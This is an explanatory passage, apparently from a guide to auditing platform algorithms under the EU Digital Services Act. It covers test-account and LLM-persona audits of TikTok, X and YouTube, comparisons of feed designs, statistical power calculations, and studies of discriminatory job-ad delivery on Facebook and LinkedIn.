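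Repeating the audit took roughly nine person-months over five months. TikTok had changed the structure of its pages, and the feed now contained advertisements and live streams that the old program couldn't handle. Mosnar and colleagues conclude that findings from a single audit often hold only for a short time, and they published their code and data so that others can run the study again. A regulator checking whether a platform has kept a promise needs repeated audits more than a larger one-off study. The practical lesson for anyone building test accounts now is to control viewing time closely and to check that each button has an effect before treating it as an input.

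### Accounts run by language models

Researchers have begun to let a language model decide what a test account does, instead of scripting its actions. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 such accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024, starting on the day of the American presidential election.

The team wrote 14 personas, each with an age, sex, place of residence, education and political outlook drawn from census and survey data. For each post in the feed, GPT-4o received the text and the persona's description and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty gave X the persona's own details, and three other groups of 20 each changed one signal: the birth date, the display name (to suggest the other sex), or the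 IP address, from which X could infer a location.

This design solves a problem with comparing real people. A 25-year-old and a 55-year-old differ in what they click as well as in age, so a difference between their feeds could come from either. Here the description that governs behaviour stays the same while the visible age changes. The team writes the effect as

Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π]

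where *Y* is the outcome, such as the share of political posts, *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the original and changed signals, and π is the rule by which the account behaves. E stands for the average over many accounts. The same rule doesn't mean the same clicks. If X shows the "older" account different posts, the model will react to those, and the feed will shift further. Δ includes this whole chain, as it would for a real user, and not only X's first response to the birth date.

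Changing a signal often had an effect for individual personas, but in different directions, so the average effect across all personas was close to zero. For example, if a younger profile raises the share of political posts by four points for a conservative persona and lowers it by four for a progressive one, the average effect is zero even though X changed what it showed both personas. An investigator who tests one typical user could easily miss these effects.

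It is less clear which personas X treated differently. The number of significant effects was about twice what chance would produce, so roughly half of them are probably false positives, but the count alone is not enough to identify them.

Language models can also be used to audit video platforms. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), the researchers used a model to predict, from each video's description and transcript, how a user with a given interest and stance would react. They routed the accounts through American home internet connections, set the language and time zone to match, and checked that the browser didn't leak the true location. Such checks also matter in European studies, because an account set to Lisbon that connects from a data centre in Frankfurt may receive a feed that no Portuguese user would see.

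These accounts are more varied than scripted ones, but they shouldn't be treated as real people, because GPT-4o's portrayal of a conservative pensioner, for example, may be a caricature. Morosini and colleagues reply that any such bias is the same in all groups of a persona, so it cancels out when the groups are compared. That is a fair defence when measuring the effect of a birth date, but it doesn't support claims about what conservative pensioners see.

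### Checking particular duties

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) proposes using simulated users to check compliance with the DSA's duties on recommenders, minors and sensitive data.

| Duty | What to vary | Possible sign of a breach | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the main ranking parameters (Article 27) | A stated parameter, and a plausible one that the platform doesn't mention | The unstated input has a strong effect, or the stated one has none | The input works only through another, such as longer viewing |
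| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | Viewing history | Feeds still differ by more than the noise baseline | The accounts differ in location, language or time of use |
| No advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data (Article 26(3)) | Signs of a religion or an illness | Advertisements follow the trait | The advertisement matches the video next to it |
| No advertisements to minors based on profiling (Article 28(2)) | The interests of accounts with a declared age under 18 | Advertisements follow the interests | The advertisement matches the video next to it |

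*Stated parameters.* A platform's explanations for its recommendations can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. This is good evidence that the explanations are unreliable, but a wrong explanation isn't automatically a breach of Article 27, which concerns the parameters listed in the terms and conditions. The DSA doesn't define when a parameter is important enough to be listed, so an investigator should report the size of each input's effect. A lawyer can then argue about whether the input had to be listed.

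*The feed without profiling.* Suppose one group of accounts has watched dieting videos for a week and another has watched football. In the ordinary feed, the two groups differ in 85% of their videos, while identical accounts differ in 40%. After both groups switch profiling off, they differ in 41%, so the viewing history no longer seems to matter. A figure of 60% would be evidence that it still does. The study needs the comparison in the ordinary feed to show that the accounts had built up histories the recommender could recognise. Without it, 41% might only mean that a week of watching was too short. A small study still can't exclude a small effect, so the report should state the smallest difference the study could have detected.

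Article 28(2) forbids advertising to minors based on profiling, but not advertising based on the video being watched, such as football boots beside a football video. An investigator can test for profiling by creating two accounts with a declared age of 14 and giving them different interests. Both accounts then watch the same neutral videos, and the investigator records only the advertisements shown at this stage. The investigator should repeat the procedure with two adult accounts. If the advertisements differ between the adult accounts but not between the minors' accounts, the ban appears to be working. If they differ in neither pair, the accounts probably failed to establish recognisable interests, so the test is inconclusive.

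The same routine works for sensitive data under Article 26(3), although the result is harder to interpret. An account that watches videos about living with diabetes may start to receive advertisements for sugar-free food. The platform may have inferred an illness, or only an interest in cooking. Repeating the test with an account that watches ordinary cooking videos would help tell these apart. If doubt remains, a compliance auditor can check which categories the platform has assigned to the account.

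### How these experiments go wrong

*The platform detects the accounts.* It may suspend them, which the team will notice, or quietly limit what they can do, which the team may miss. Signs of detection include missing sessions and likes that don't appear in the account's own records. Morosini and colleagues added human-like pauses, created their accounts gradually and started sessions at random times. Even so, X could temporarily lock an account, which would then lose sessions until its email address was verified. Such losses harm a study most when they differ between groups. If X had locked more of the accounts with women's names, those still running would no longer have been comparable with the other accounts. The team found no sign of this, and every report should include the same check.

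*The accounts don't behave like people.* In the study by Mosnar and colleagues, the standard account watched every video to the end, stopping after two minutes if it was longer, whereas earlier research on real viewing histories found that people don't finish most videos. The accounts on X had instructions to do something active at least once every five posts. They also paused on each post while the model selected an action, which a platform could mistake for interest. Running two or three versions of the behaviour will show whether a result disappears when the behaviour changes slightly, which is a warning sign. Donated data can show which version is closest to real use.

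*The system changes during the study.* The noise baseline can reveal this as long as the pairs of identical accounts keep running throughout. If the paired accounts differ in 40% of their videos in the first week and 60% in the second, the platform may have changed its software, or a big news story may have changed what people upload. Researchers can still compare accounts that ran at the same time, but not this week's treated accounts with last week's controls.

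*The team tests too many hypotheses.* At the usual threshold, a test has a 5% chance of reporting an effect where there is none. A team that tests 20 inputs, none of which matters, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Fourteen personas and three signals give 42 comparisons for each outcome, and about two of them would look significant by chance. A single striking result from a study of many inputs is therefore suspect, particularly if the team doesn't report how many it tried. The team can name one main hypothesis in advance, or divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for 20 tests. Dividing the threshold makes real effects harder to detect, so it is usually better to retest a surprising result with new accounts.

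## Measuring how much an algorithm adds to a risk

Suppose 6% of the videos in a girl's feed encourage extreme food restriction. This figure describes her exposure, but not how much of it comes from the recommender. She might have seen nearly as many of these videos if the app had simply shown her the latest posts from people she follows. A risk-measuring study therefore needs a second condition, and the effect is the difference between the two:

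effect = E[*Y* | the algorithm as it is] − E[*Y* | the comparison]

*Y* is the outcome, here the share of harmful videos, and E is again the average over many accounts or users. If the comparison feed contains 4% harmful videos, the recommender adds two percentage points.

### Six steps, by experiment or by observation

Panigutti and colleagues set out six steps, five of which are the same as in reverse engineering: scope, hypotheses, design, data collection and analysis. The scope must also name one risk and the part of Article 34 that covers it. If the outcome depends on what the content is, the investigator labels the content before the analysis. The investigator also writes down the study's assumptions, for example that a girl would watch the videos her feed offers, and finally checks whether the result holds if those assumptions change.

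An investigator can run an experiment, interacting with the algorithm and deciding which accounts receive the treatment, or an observational study, analysing what the algorithm has already done.

The review presents a study of misinformation on YouTube by Hussein and colleagues (2020) as a model experiment. Automated accounts built up different watch histories by watching popular videos that took a particular stance on conspiracy theories. The outcome was the number of misinformative videos that YouTube then recommended. The team also varied the accounts' age and gender, and kept the browser and cookie handling the same. People labelled the recommended videos using rules fixed beforehand. The statistical tests didn't assume that the data follow a bell curve, which is sensible when a few accounts may receive far more misinformation than the rest.

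That experiment compares accounts with different histories, so it can show how much a history of conspiracy videos adds to later recommendations, but not what YouTube's users would see without a recommender.

Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied whether YouTube moderates comments differently under left-wing and right-wing videos. They could not run an experiment because nobody can randomly assign a political leaning to an existing video. Instead, they scraped comments, took the videos' political labels from earlier research, and compared how often comments had been moderated. They were concerned that differences in how much engagement the videos attracted and how much hate speech the comments contained could confound the comparison.

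To see why hate speech matters, suppose there are 10,000 comments on each political side, and the platform removes 30% of hateful comments and 2% of all others, regardless of side.

| | Hateful comments | Other comments | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing videos | 2,000 | 8,000 | 600 + 160 | 7.6% |
| Left-wing videos | 1,000 | 9,000 | 300 + 180 | 4.8% |

The overall rates suggest a bias against the right, but it disappears when hateful and non-hateful comments are analysed separately. This adjustment works only for confounders that researchers have thought of and measured well. If the hate speech labels were biased against one side, adjusting for them could hide a real bias in moderation. Jiang and colleagues did not measure noise, but they did check their assumptions about why comments were missing, since it is hard to tell from scraped data whether a moderator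 removed a comment or its author deleted it.

Observational studies give weaker evidence of cause than experiments, but they can cover millions of real posts and past events such as an election, and they are sometimes the only ethical choice.

### Compared with what?

Most disagreements about whether algorithms cause harm are partly disagreements about the comparison.

| The algorithm's feed compared with | What the difference shows | Main weakness |
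|---|---|---|
| A chronological feed | What ranking changes, given the accounts a user follows | The algorithm may have influenced whom the user follows |
| Another ranking | What one change of design would achieve | Somebody has to build the other ranking |
| What the user would have sought anyway | What the recommender adds to the user's own taste | Nobody can observe this directly |
| The feed of a different kind of user | Whether the algorithm treats the two alike | It doesn't show what the algorithm adds for either |
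| Everything that people posted | Whose posts the algorithm favours | Equal visibility for every post may not be a fair standard |

The choice of comparison can change the sign of the result. For example, the girl's ordinary feed might contain 6% harmful videos, her chronological feed 3%, and the feed without profiling 4%. When she ignores the feed and searches for herself, 9% of what she watches might be harmful. The recommender then adds three percentage points compared with the chronological feed, adds two compared with the feed without profiling, and removes three compared with her own searches. All three figures are correct, so a company that wants to look harmless can report the last one.

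The last comparison wouldn't clear the company under the Digital Services Act, because Article 34 covers risks from the use of a service as well as from its design, and the girl still finds the videos there. For deciding on countermeasures under Article 35, a comparison with another ranking is the most useful because it estimates what the platform could gain by switching. The report should always name the comparison in the same sentence as the result.

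### X's ranking against a chronological feed

Twitter, now X, lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so outsiders can compare them without the company's help. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the team fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. Because every participant rated both feeds, differences between people could not explain any difference in ratings between the feeds.

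The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) than tweets in the chronological feed. A standard deviation measures how far individual tweets typically lie from the average, so 0.24 is a modest shift and 0.47 is a clear one. The ranked tweets also made people feel slightly worse about their political opponents (0.17). Participants liked the ranked tweets a little more overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

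That last result weakens the defence that the algorithm just gives people what they want. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A platform that ranked posts by what users say they want, instead of what they click on, might therefore reduce their exposure to hostility but increase the risk of isolating them from opposing views.

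The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The team measured their feelings tweet by tweet rather than lasting changes in attitude.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested for such a change. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the ranked one, so the team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as the effect of switching it off.

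| After seven weeks | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
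| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

Every figure in the last column could easily be due to chance, even though the group in that column was three times as large and so gave more precise estimates. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

Whom people follow seems to explain this. Among the first 100 posts in each feed, the share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and the share from news organisations was 15.5 points lower. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too, so turning the algorithm off doesn't undo the effect. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds was nine points higher than in those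 of people who had never switched.

A chronological feed used as the comparison doesn't fully remove the algorithm's influence, because years of recommendations may have shaped which accounts a user follows. The feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, reposted by accounts they do. According to the data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), these made up about two fifths of the accounts in participants' chronological Twitter feeds in February 2023.

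The asymmetry also changes how to interpret an earlier experiment. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes. This is evidence only that switching the ranking off makes little difference to the political attitudes of people who have used it for years. It would not support a platform's claim, in a risk assessment, that its ranking is politically harmless.

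The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the people in each group, because the study assigned feeds at random but participants had chosen their earlier feed themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more often had a degree. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish to stay in control, might still have made them react differently.

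About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always stayed on their assigned feed. The main analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they stayed on that feed. This usually makes an effect look somewhat smaller, but excluding people who left their feed would be worse, because they probably differ from those who stayed.

Widmer, one of the four researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the effects on opinions, about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, are small by the usual conventions, but that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used ranked feeds for years. That is a good reason to run longer studies, but the result can't simply be multiplied by the number of years, because opinions may shift quickly at first and then stop. The University of St.Gallen also suggests that party identity may take much longer to change than an experiment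 lasts. That may be true, but seven weeks is too short to tell a slow effect from no effect.

### Testing a different ranking

One way to test whether exposure to content causes harm is to change what people see and then ask them how they feel. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this on X without the company's involvement. The researchers' browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, sent it to a language model for scoring, and reordered the posts before they appeared.

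The model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of them counted as divisive. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw in the first three days, before the extension changed anything. For the next seven days, one group saw almost none of them and another saw about a quarter more than usual. Each had its own control group, whose feeds were not reordered. In all, 1,256 people completed the study in the summer of 2024.

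Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those shown fewer divisive posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those shown more ended 2.5 degrees colder. The team equates changes of this size with roughly three years of the recent rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The uncertainty is large. For the warmer group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Answers to questions inside the feed also showed changes in anger and sadness, but these had disappeared by the final survey. The experiment found no clear effect on how often people reposted or liked posts.

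This is strong evidence that divisive posts affect people. It doesn't show how much X's algorithm contributes, because the study compared X's ranking with an altered version of it, and a chronological feed might contain just as many such posts. The work by Milli and colleagues partly fills this gap by showing that the ranking raises hostile content above the chronological level. Both steps from algorithm to harm therefore have experimental support. But multiplying the two effects to get a single number would be a mistake, because the studies defined hostile posts differently and took place more than a year apart.

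The method suits the fasting case rather well. Researchers could remove fasting videos from the feeds of a random half of the volunteers, then ask all of them about eating and mood some weeks later. One practical obstacle is that the extension works in a web browser, so Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only there, but a fourteen-year-old is more likely to use a phone.

Researchers can also test several alternatives at once. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) assigned each participant to an unaltered feed or to one of five new rankings, four designed to reduce polarisation and one to increase knowledge of the news. The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance, including mental health, so readers know that there were 50 comparisons (five rankings on ten outcomes) and can allow for false positives.

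### What people would have watched anyway

In an ordinary test-account study of "rabbit holes", a program clicks on whatever the platform recommends and records which videos it reaches. If those videos are extreme, the recommender appears responsible. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, object that this omits the key comparison with where the same user would have gone without following the recommendations.

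They started from the browsing records of a large American panel and selected 125 people, 93 of whom watched far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, so that YouTube would see four users with identical tastes. Then they separated. One went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The others ignored the person and followed a rule: the video at the top of the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The team defines the part played by the user's own preference as

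preference = *y*(real user's path) − *y*(path that follows the recommender)

where *y* is how partisan the videos are. If the recommender were pulling people towards the extremes, the difference would be negative. It was positive for all three rules and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. On average, the recommendations were more moderate than what these people actually watched.

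In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

The study seriously challenges the idea that YouTube radicalises its users, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. But it does not clear YouTube in general, because it compares people using YouTube normally with a program that leaves every choice to YouTube. Those people also saw recommendations and presumably clicked on some, so the study does not show what they would have watched without the recommender.

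The other reason is that averages can hide rare cases. Only 32 of the 125 people watched mostly centrist content. If the recommender led one such viewer in a thousand to extreme videos, a sample of 32 would have a 97% chance of including none of those viewers. On a service with 45 million users, one in a thousand is 45,000 people.

### Election campaigns and test accounts

Researchers studying an election can rarely recruit enough real users in every region before the vote, so many rely on test accounts. The largest recent example, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), reports 323 experiments in New York, Texas and Georgia.

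Every week from late April to early November 2024, the team set up 21 new accounts on real phones with simulated locations. Most watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, and a few watched none. The accounts then scrolled through the "For You" feed for six days. Three language models classified the videos from their transcripts, and the team used the majority label.

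*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* found that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content matching their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw.

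This design compares each party's side with the other and assumes that an even-handed feed would treat both alike. But the supply of videos may differ between the two sides. The Republican channels used for training more often belonged to independent creators, and the Democratic ones to politicians. If independent creators make more entertaining videos, any algorithm that rewards attention will favour their videos.

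To test this explanation, the team built 48 statistical models that predicted the skew from likes, comments, shares and follower numbers. The real skew was larger than every model predicted, so popularity probably doesn't explain the whole difference. However, the models didn't include how long people watch, which Mosnar and colleagues found to be the strongest signal on TikTok. If Republican videos held viewers for longer without earning more likes, the models wouldn't account for it. The team doesn't claim to know whether the skew comes from deliberate design or from the system's response to what people post and watch.

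A platform can change its algorithm during a study, especially one that lasts 27 weeks. The design deals with this quite well. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), explains that the team compared each Republican account only with a Democratic one from the same week and state, so a change to the algorithm would have affected both. But because the team started again with new accounts each week, the results describe a new user's first week and may not hold for someone who has used TikTok for years.

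Training can also fail unnoticed. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers first had accounts passively watch videos from one political side, but this was not enough to give their feeds a political slant. They changed the training and checked each account's recommendations before measuring anything.

Morosini and colleagues used a language model to run accounts on X that browsed both the ranked and the chronological feeds. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts. It did not contain more left-leaning posts on average, and accounts with right-leaning personas saw fewer of them there than in the chronological feed.

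A German case is closer to the DSA's concern with elections. Grabowicz (2025), in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, compared how much 436 politicians posted with how often their posts appeared in X's default feed. The far-right AfD appeared more than any other party. Differences in engagement seem to explain part of this, and unknown factors connected with the party explain some of the rest. Post counts are a simple, public baseline, but most people would expect a lively post to spread further than a dull one, so over-representation by this measure isn't yet evidence of unfair treatment.

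Such accounts are poor substitutes for people in support of claims about users, because a program doesn't get bored, close the app in disgust or change its mind about an issue such as immigration. They work much better for claims about the platform, since the feed has to respond to whatever behaviour it receives. It remains doubtful, though, whether real users behave in ways that would produce the same response.

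Researchers can reduce that doubt in several ways. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had their accounts replay real users' histories. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 1,008 TikTok users what they saw. Republicans reported more content favourable to their own side, while Democrats reported nothing equivalent. This fits the experiment, although people's memory of a feed is unreliable and may reflect what they hope to see. The best support comes from independent studies that share few weaknesses. On X, Gauthier and colleagues recorded the feeds of real people in 2023, and Morosini and colleagues recorded those of test accounts in late 2024. Both studies found that ranking favoured right-leaning posts.

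### How many accounts are enough?

A study that is too small will usually miss a real effect, and the platform can then cite the result as evidence that its algorithm adds no risk. The investigator should therefore calculate the sample size before starting. The calculation uses four numbers: the share of harmful videos expected in the comparison feed (*p*₁), the smallest higher share worth detecting (*p*₂), the acceptable risk of a false alarm, and the *power*, which is the chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ if it exists.

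Take a rise from 4% to 6%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power. These last two choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

So each group needs about 1,860 videos if the videos are independent of each other. Videos in the same feed are not independent, because an account that has received one fasting video is more likely to receive another. As a result, 50 videos from one account provide less information than one video from each of 50 accounts.

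The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity. It is 0 if videos from the same account are no more alike than videos from different accounts, and 1 if each account receives only harmful or only harmless ones. The required number grows by the factor

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of videos per account and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation. With 50 videos per account and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Each group now needs about 11,000 videos, or 220 accounts, which makes 440 accounts for the whole study.

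Letting each account watch for longer helps less than one might expect.

| Videos per account | Accounts per group | Videos per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 354 | about 3,500 |
| 50 | 220 | about 11,000 |
| 200 | 195 | about 39,000 |

Even with endless scrolling, the study needs at least 186 accounts per group. A team with a limited labelling budget should run more accounts for a shorter time, as long as each runs long enough for the feed to adapt.

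The number of accounts needed depends heavily on the correlation, which is a guess until there are data. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.1, each group would need nearly 600 accounts. A pilot with a few dozen accounts can provide a rough estimate of the correlation. The size of the effect matters just as much. To detect a rise from 4% to 5%, each group would need about 800 accounts.

An audit will also lose some accounts. Ibrahim and colleagues planned 567 runs but could use only 323, because TikTok detected some accounts and internet connections failed. At that rate, a team would need to start with about 390 accounts per group to finish with 220.

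Few published studies are this large. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 test accounts around the 2024 election. That may be plenty for studying political videos, which are common around an election. For a rare harm, on the same assumptions, 200 accounts split into two equal groups could reliably detect a rise from 4% to about 7%, but not from 4% to 6%. This limit depends on the number of accounts, not on the more than 217,000 different videos they watched.

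A study that finds no significant difference should report the range of effects consistent with its data, such as "between one point fewer and four points more".

### From one user to a whole society

The DSA addresses harm to society, but nearly all of these experiments change only a few people's feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that such experiments can miss effects on what people post. If ranking rewards angry posts, people learn to write them, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too.

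Suppose 5% of posts were angry before a platform introduced ranking. Some years later, 10% of posts in the chronological feed are angry and 14% in the ranked feed. An experiment comparing the two feeds today would show that ranking adds four percentage points. If ranking also caused the rise in the chronological feed, its full effect is nine percentage points.

A small test can also make a countermeasure look more effective than it will be at full scale. A new ranking that hides fasting videos may work well for a thousand volunteers, because creators have no reason to notice. Once the platform applies it to everyone, creators lose viewers and may disguise their videos to win them back. A platform that relies on such a test should therefore repeat the measurement after launch.

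One answer is to vary the algorithm for whole communities. A platform could introduce a change in some countries several months before others and compare what people post as well as what they see. Only the platform can arrange this, but outsiders who know the date can take measurements before and after the change. This design makes the sample-size problem worse, because people in one country share the same news and elections. A comparison of four countries with four others therefore has eight units, however many millions of people live in them.

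Simulation takes fewer resources than an experiment. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses it to estimate how engagement would change if users moved from a ranked to a chronological feed. Estimated engagement rose instead of falling in about a third of the months examined, and the month seemed to determine the direction. The result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that a user follows everyone whose posts they shared in the previous month. Still, it suggests that findings from an experiment run in a single month may not generalize.

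A small effect on each user can also matter if it reaches many people, and reach is one of the DSA's criteria. If a recommender adds two harmful videos per hundred and a million girls each watch 200 videos a day, it causes four million additional views of harmful videos daily, though no single girl's feed would look very different. An investigator can present that total as evidence of a systemic risk, together with clinical research on how such videos affect viewers.

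## Measuring discrimination: the delivery of job advertisements

Test accounts can't easily show which job advertisements real women never receive, so researchers who study discrimination in advertising usually act as advertisers. They buy advertisements and examine who saw them. This measures *ad delivery*, the platform's choice of who sees an advertisement within the audience the advertiser selected. Platforms need not disclose this choice in their public advertisement archives.

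### How an auction sorts people

Whenever a Facebook user reaches a space for an advertisement, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisements whose audience includes that user. The highest bidder doesn't always win. The winner is the advertisement with the highest "total value", which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give as

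total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for them.

Suppose a garage advertises for a mechanic and selects all adults in Utrecht as its audience. It bids €2 per click, and its advertisement has a quality score of 0.01. The platform predicts a 3% chance that Tom will click and a 1% chance that Anna will. The advertisement is worth 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 for Tom and 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 for Anna. If a shoe shop's advertisement is worth 0.05 for each of them, Tom sees the job advertisement and Anna sees the shoe advertisement, although the garage wanted to reach both.

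Anna could also miss the job advertisement even if the platform thought her as likely to click as Tom. Shops may bid more to reach women than men, and a garage with a small budget will then lose more of the auctions for women. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) name three main causes of skewed delivery: predicted relevance, competition, and real differences in how often groups respond to an advertisement.

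That third cause gives platforms their best defence, but it does not justify hiding the job from Anna, who may be a trained mechanic. If women click on advertisements for mechanics less often than men, the prediction is accurate on average, and the garage would get fewer clicks under equal delivery.

### Same audience, same budget

Before 2019, outsiders suspected that ad delivery itself could discriminate, but they couldn't separate its effects from those of advertisers' choices. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) did so by running hundreds of Facebook advertisements, at a cost of more than $8,500.

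The researchers first ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones, which is consistent with women being more expensive to reach. The researchers therefore kept the budget constant in their other experiments.

The researchers next varied the content of the advertisements. One about bodybuilding went to an audience more than 75% male, and one about cosmetics to an audience more than 90% female. The image accounted for most of the difference. When the researchers swapped the two images after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, while both groups clicked about as often as before.

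To test whether Facebook's software was analysing the images, the team made them 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture. When the team targeted all American adults, the audience was about 60% male for the invisible "male" images and about 45% male for the invisible "female" ones. Users could hardly have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so this is strong evidence that Facebook classified the images automatically and used the result to choose viewers.

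For the job test, the team advertised 11 occupations for 24 hours, using five images for each. All the advertisements had the same target audience and bidding strategy. Advertisements for lumberjack jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white in the most extreme cases. Those for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Because the advertisements ran at the same time, rival advertisers and the mix of people online affected them all equally. The differences in their audiences must therefore come from how the platform handled their content.

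Facebook could still defend the lumberjack result by arguing that its software was merely finding suitable candidates, since more men than women have worked in forestry. American law lets employers prefer people with a genuine occupational qualification.

### Jobs that need the same qualifications

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) simultaneously advertised two jobs that require the same qualifications but have different proportions of women in practice. Anyone qualified to deliver pizzas for Domino's is also qualified to deliver groceries for Instacart, so if the Instacart advertisement reaches relatively more women, differences in qualifications can't be the reason.

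| Pair of jobs | Women in comparable work | Facebook: runs with significant skew | LinkedIn: runs with significant skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver at Domino's / Instacart | 2% / more than 50% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer at Nvidia / Netflix | 19% of all staff / 35% of technical staff | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate at a car dealer / jeweller | 17.9% / 62% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The figures for the share of women in these jobs are rough. The one for Domino's drivers, for example, comes from a British pay report, although the advertisement ran in North Carolina. This hardly matters, because the design only requires that one job has a clearly higher share of men than the other.

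On Facebook, the skew was in the same direction as in the existing workforce. The team had asked Facebook to reach people likely to apply. Facebook could have blamed the skew on the advertiser's choice of goal, so the team repeated the test with the goal of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each pair still showed a significant skew. The choice of goal therefore explains only part of the effect.

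The LinkedIn result needs more caution. The single significant run barely passed the threshold, and nine tests have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But the tests could also have missed a real gap. In one driver run, the team could infer gender for roughly 900 impressions (displays of an advertisement), and women made up 49% of those for Domino's and 54% of those for Instacart. A run of that size would reliably detect only a gap of about nine percentage points or more. LinkedIn evidently behaved differently from Facebook, but it may still have had a smaller bias.

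### One result, several measures

Suppose an auditor in the Netherlands runs two paired advertisements, each with 10,000 impressions. Women receive 48% of the impressions for the first job and 40% for the second. The gap is eight percentage points. To check whether chance could explain it, Imana and colleagues use the standard formula

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, *p* is the share in both advertisements combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of impressions. Here z = 0.08 / √(0.44 × 0.56 × 0.0002), or about 11. Anything above 1.96 counts as significant at the usual threshold.

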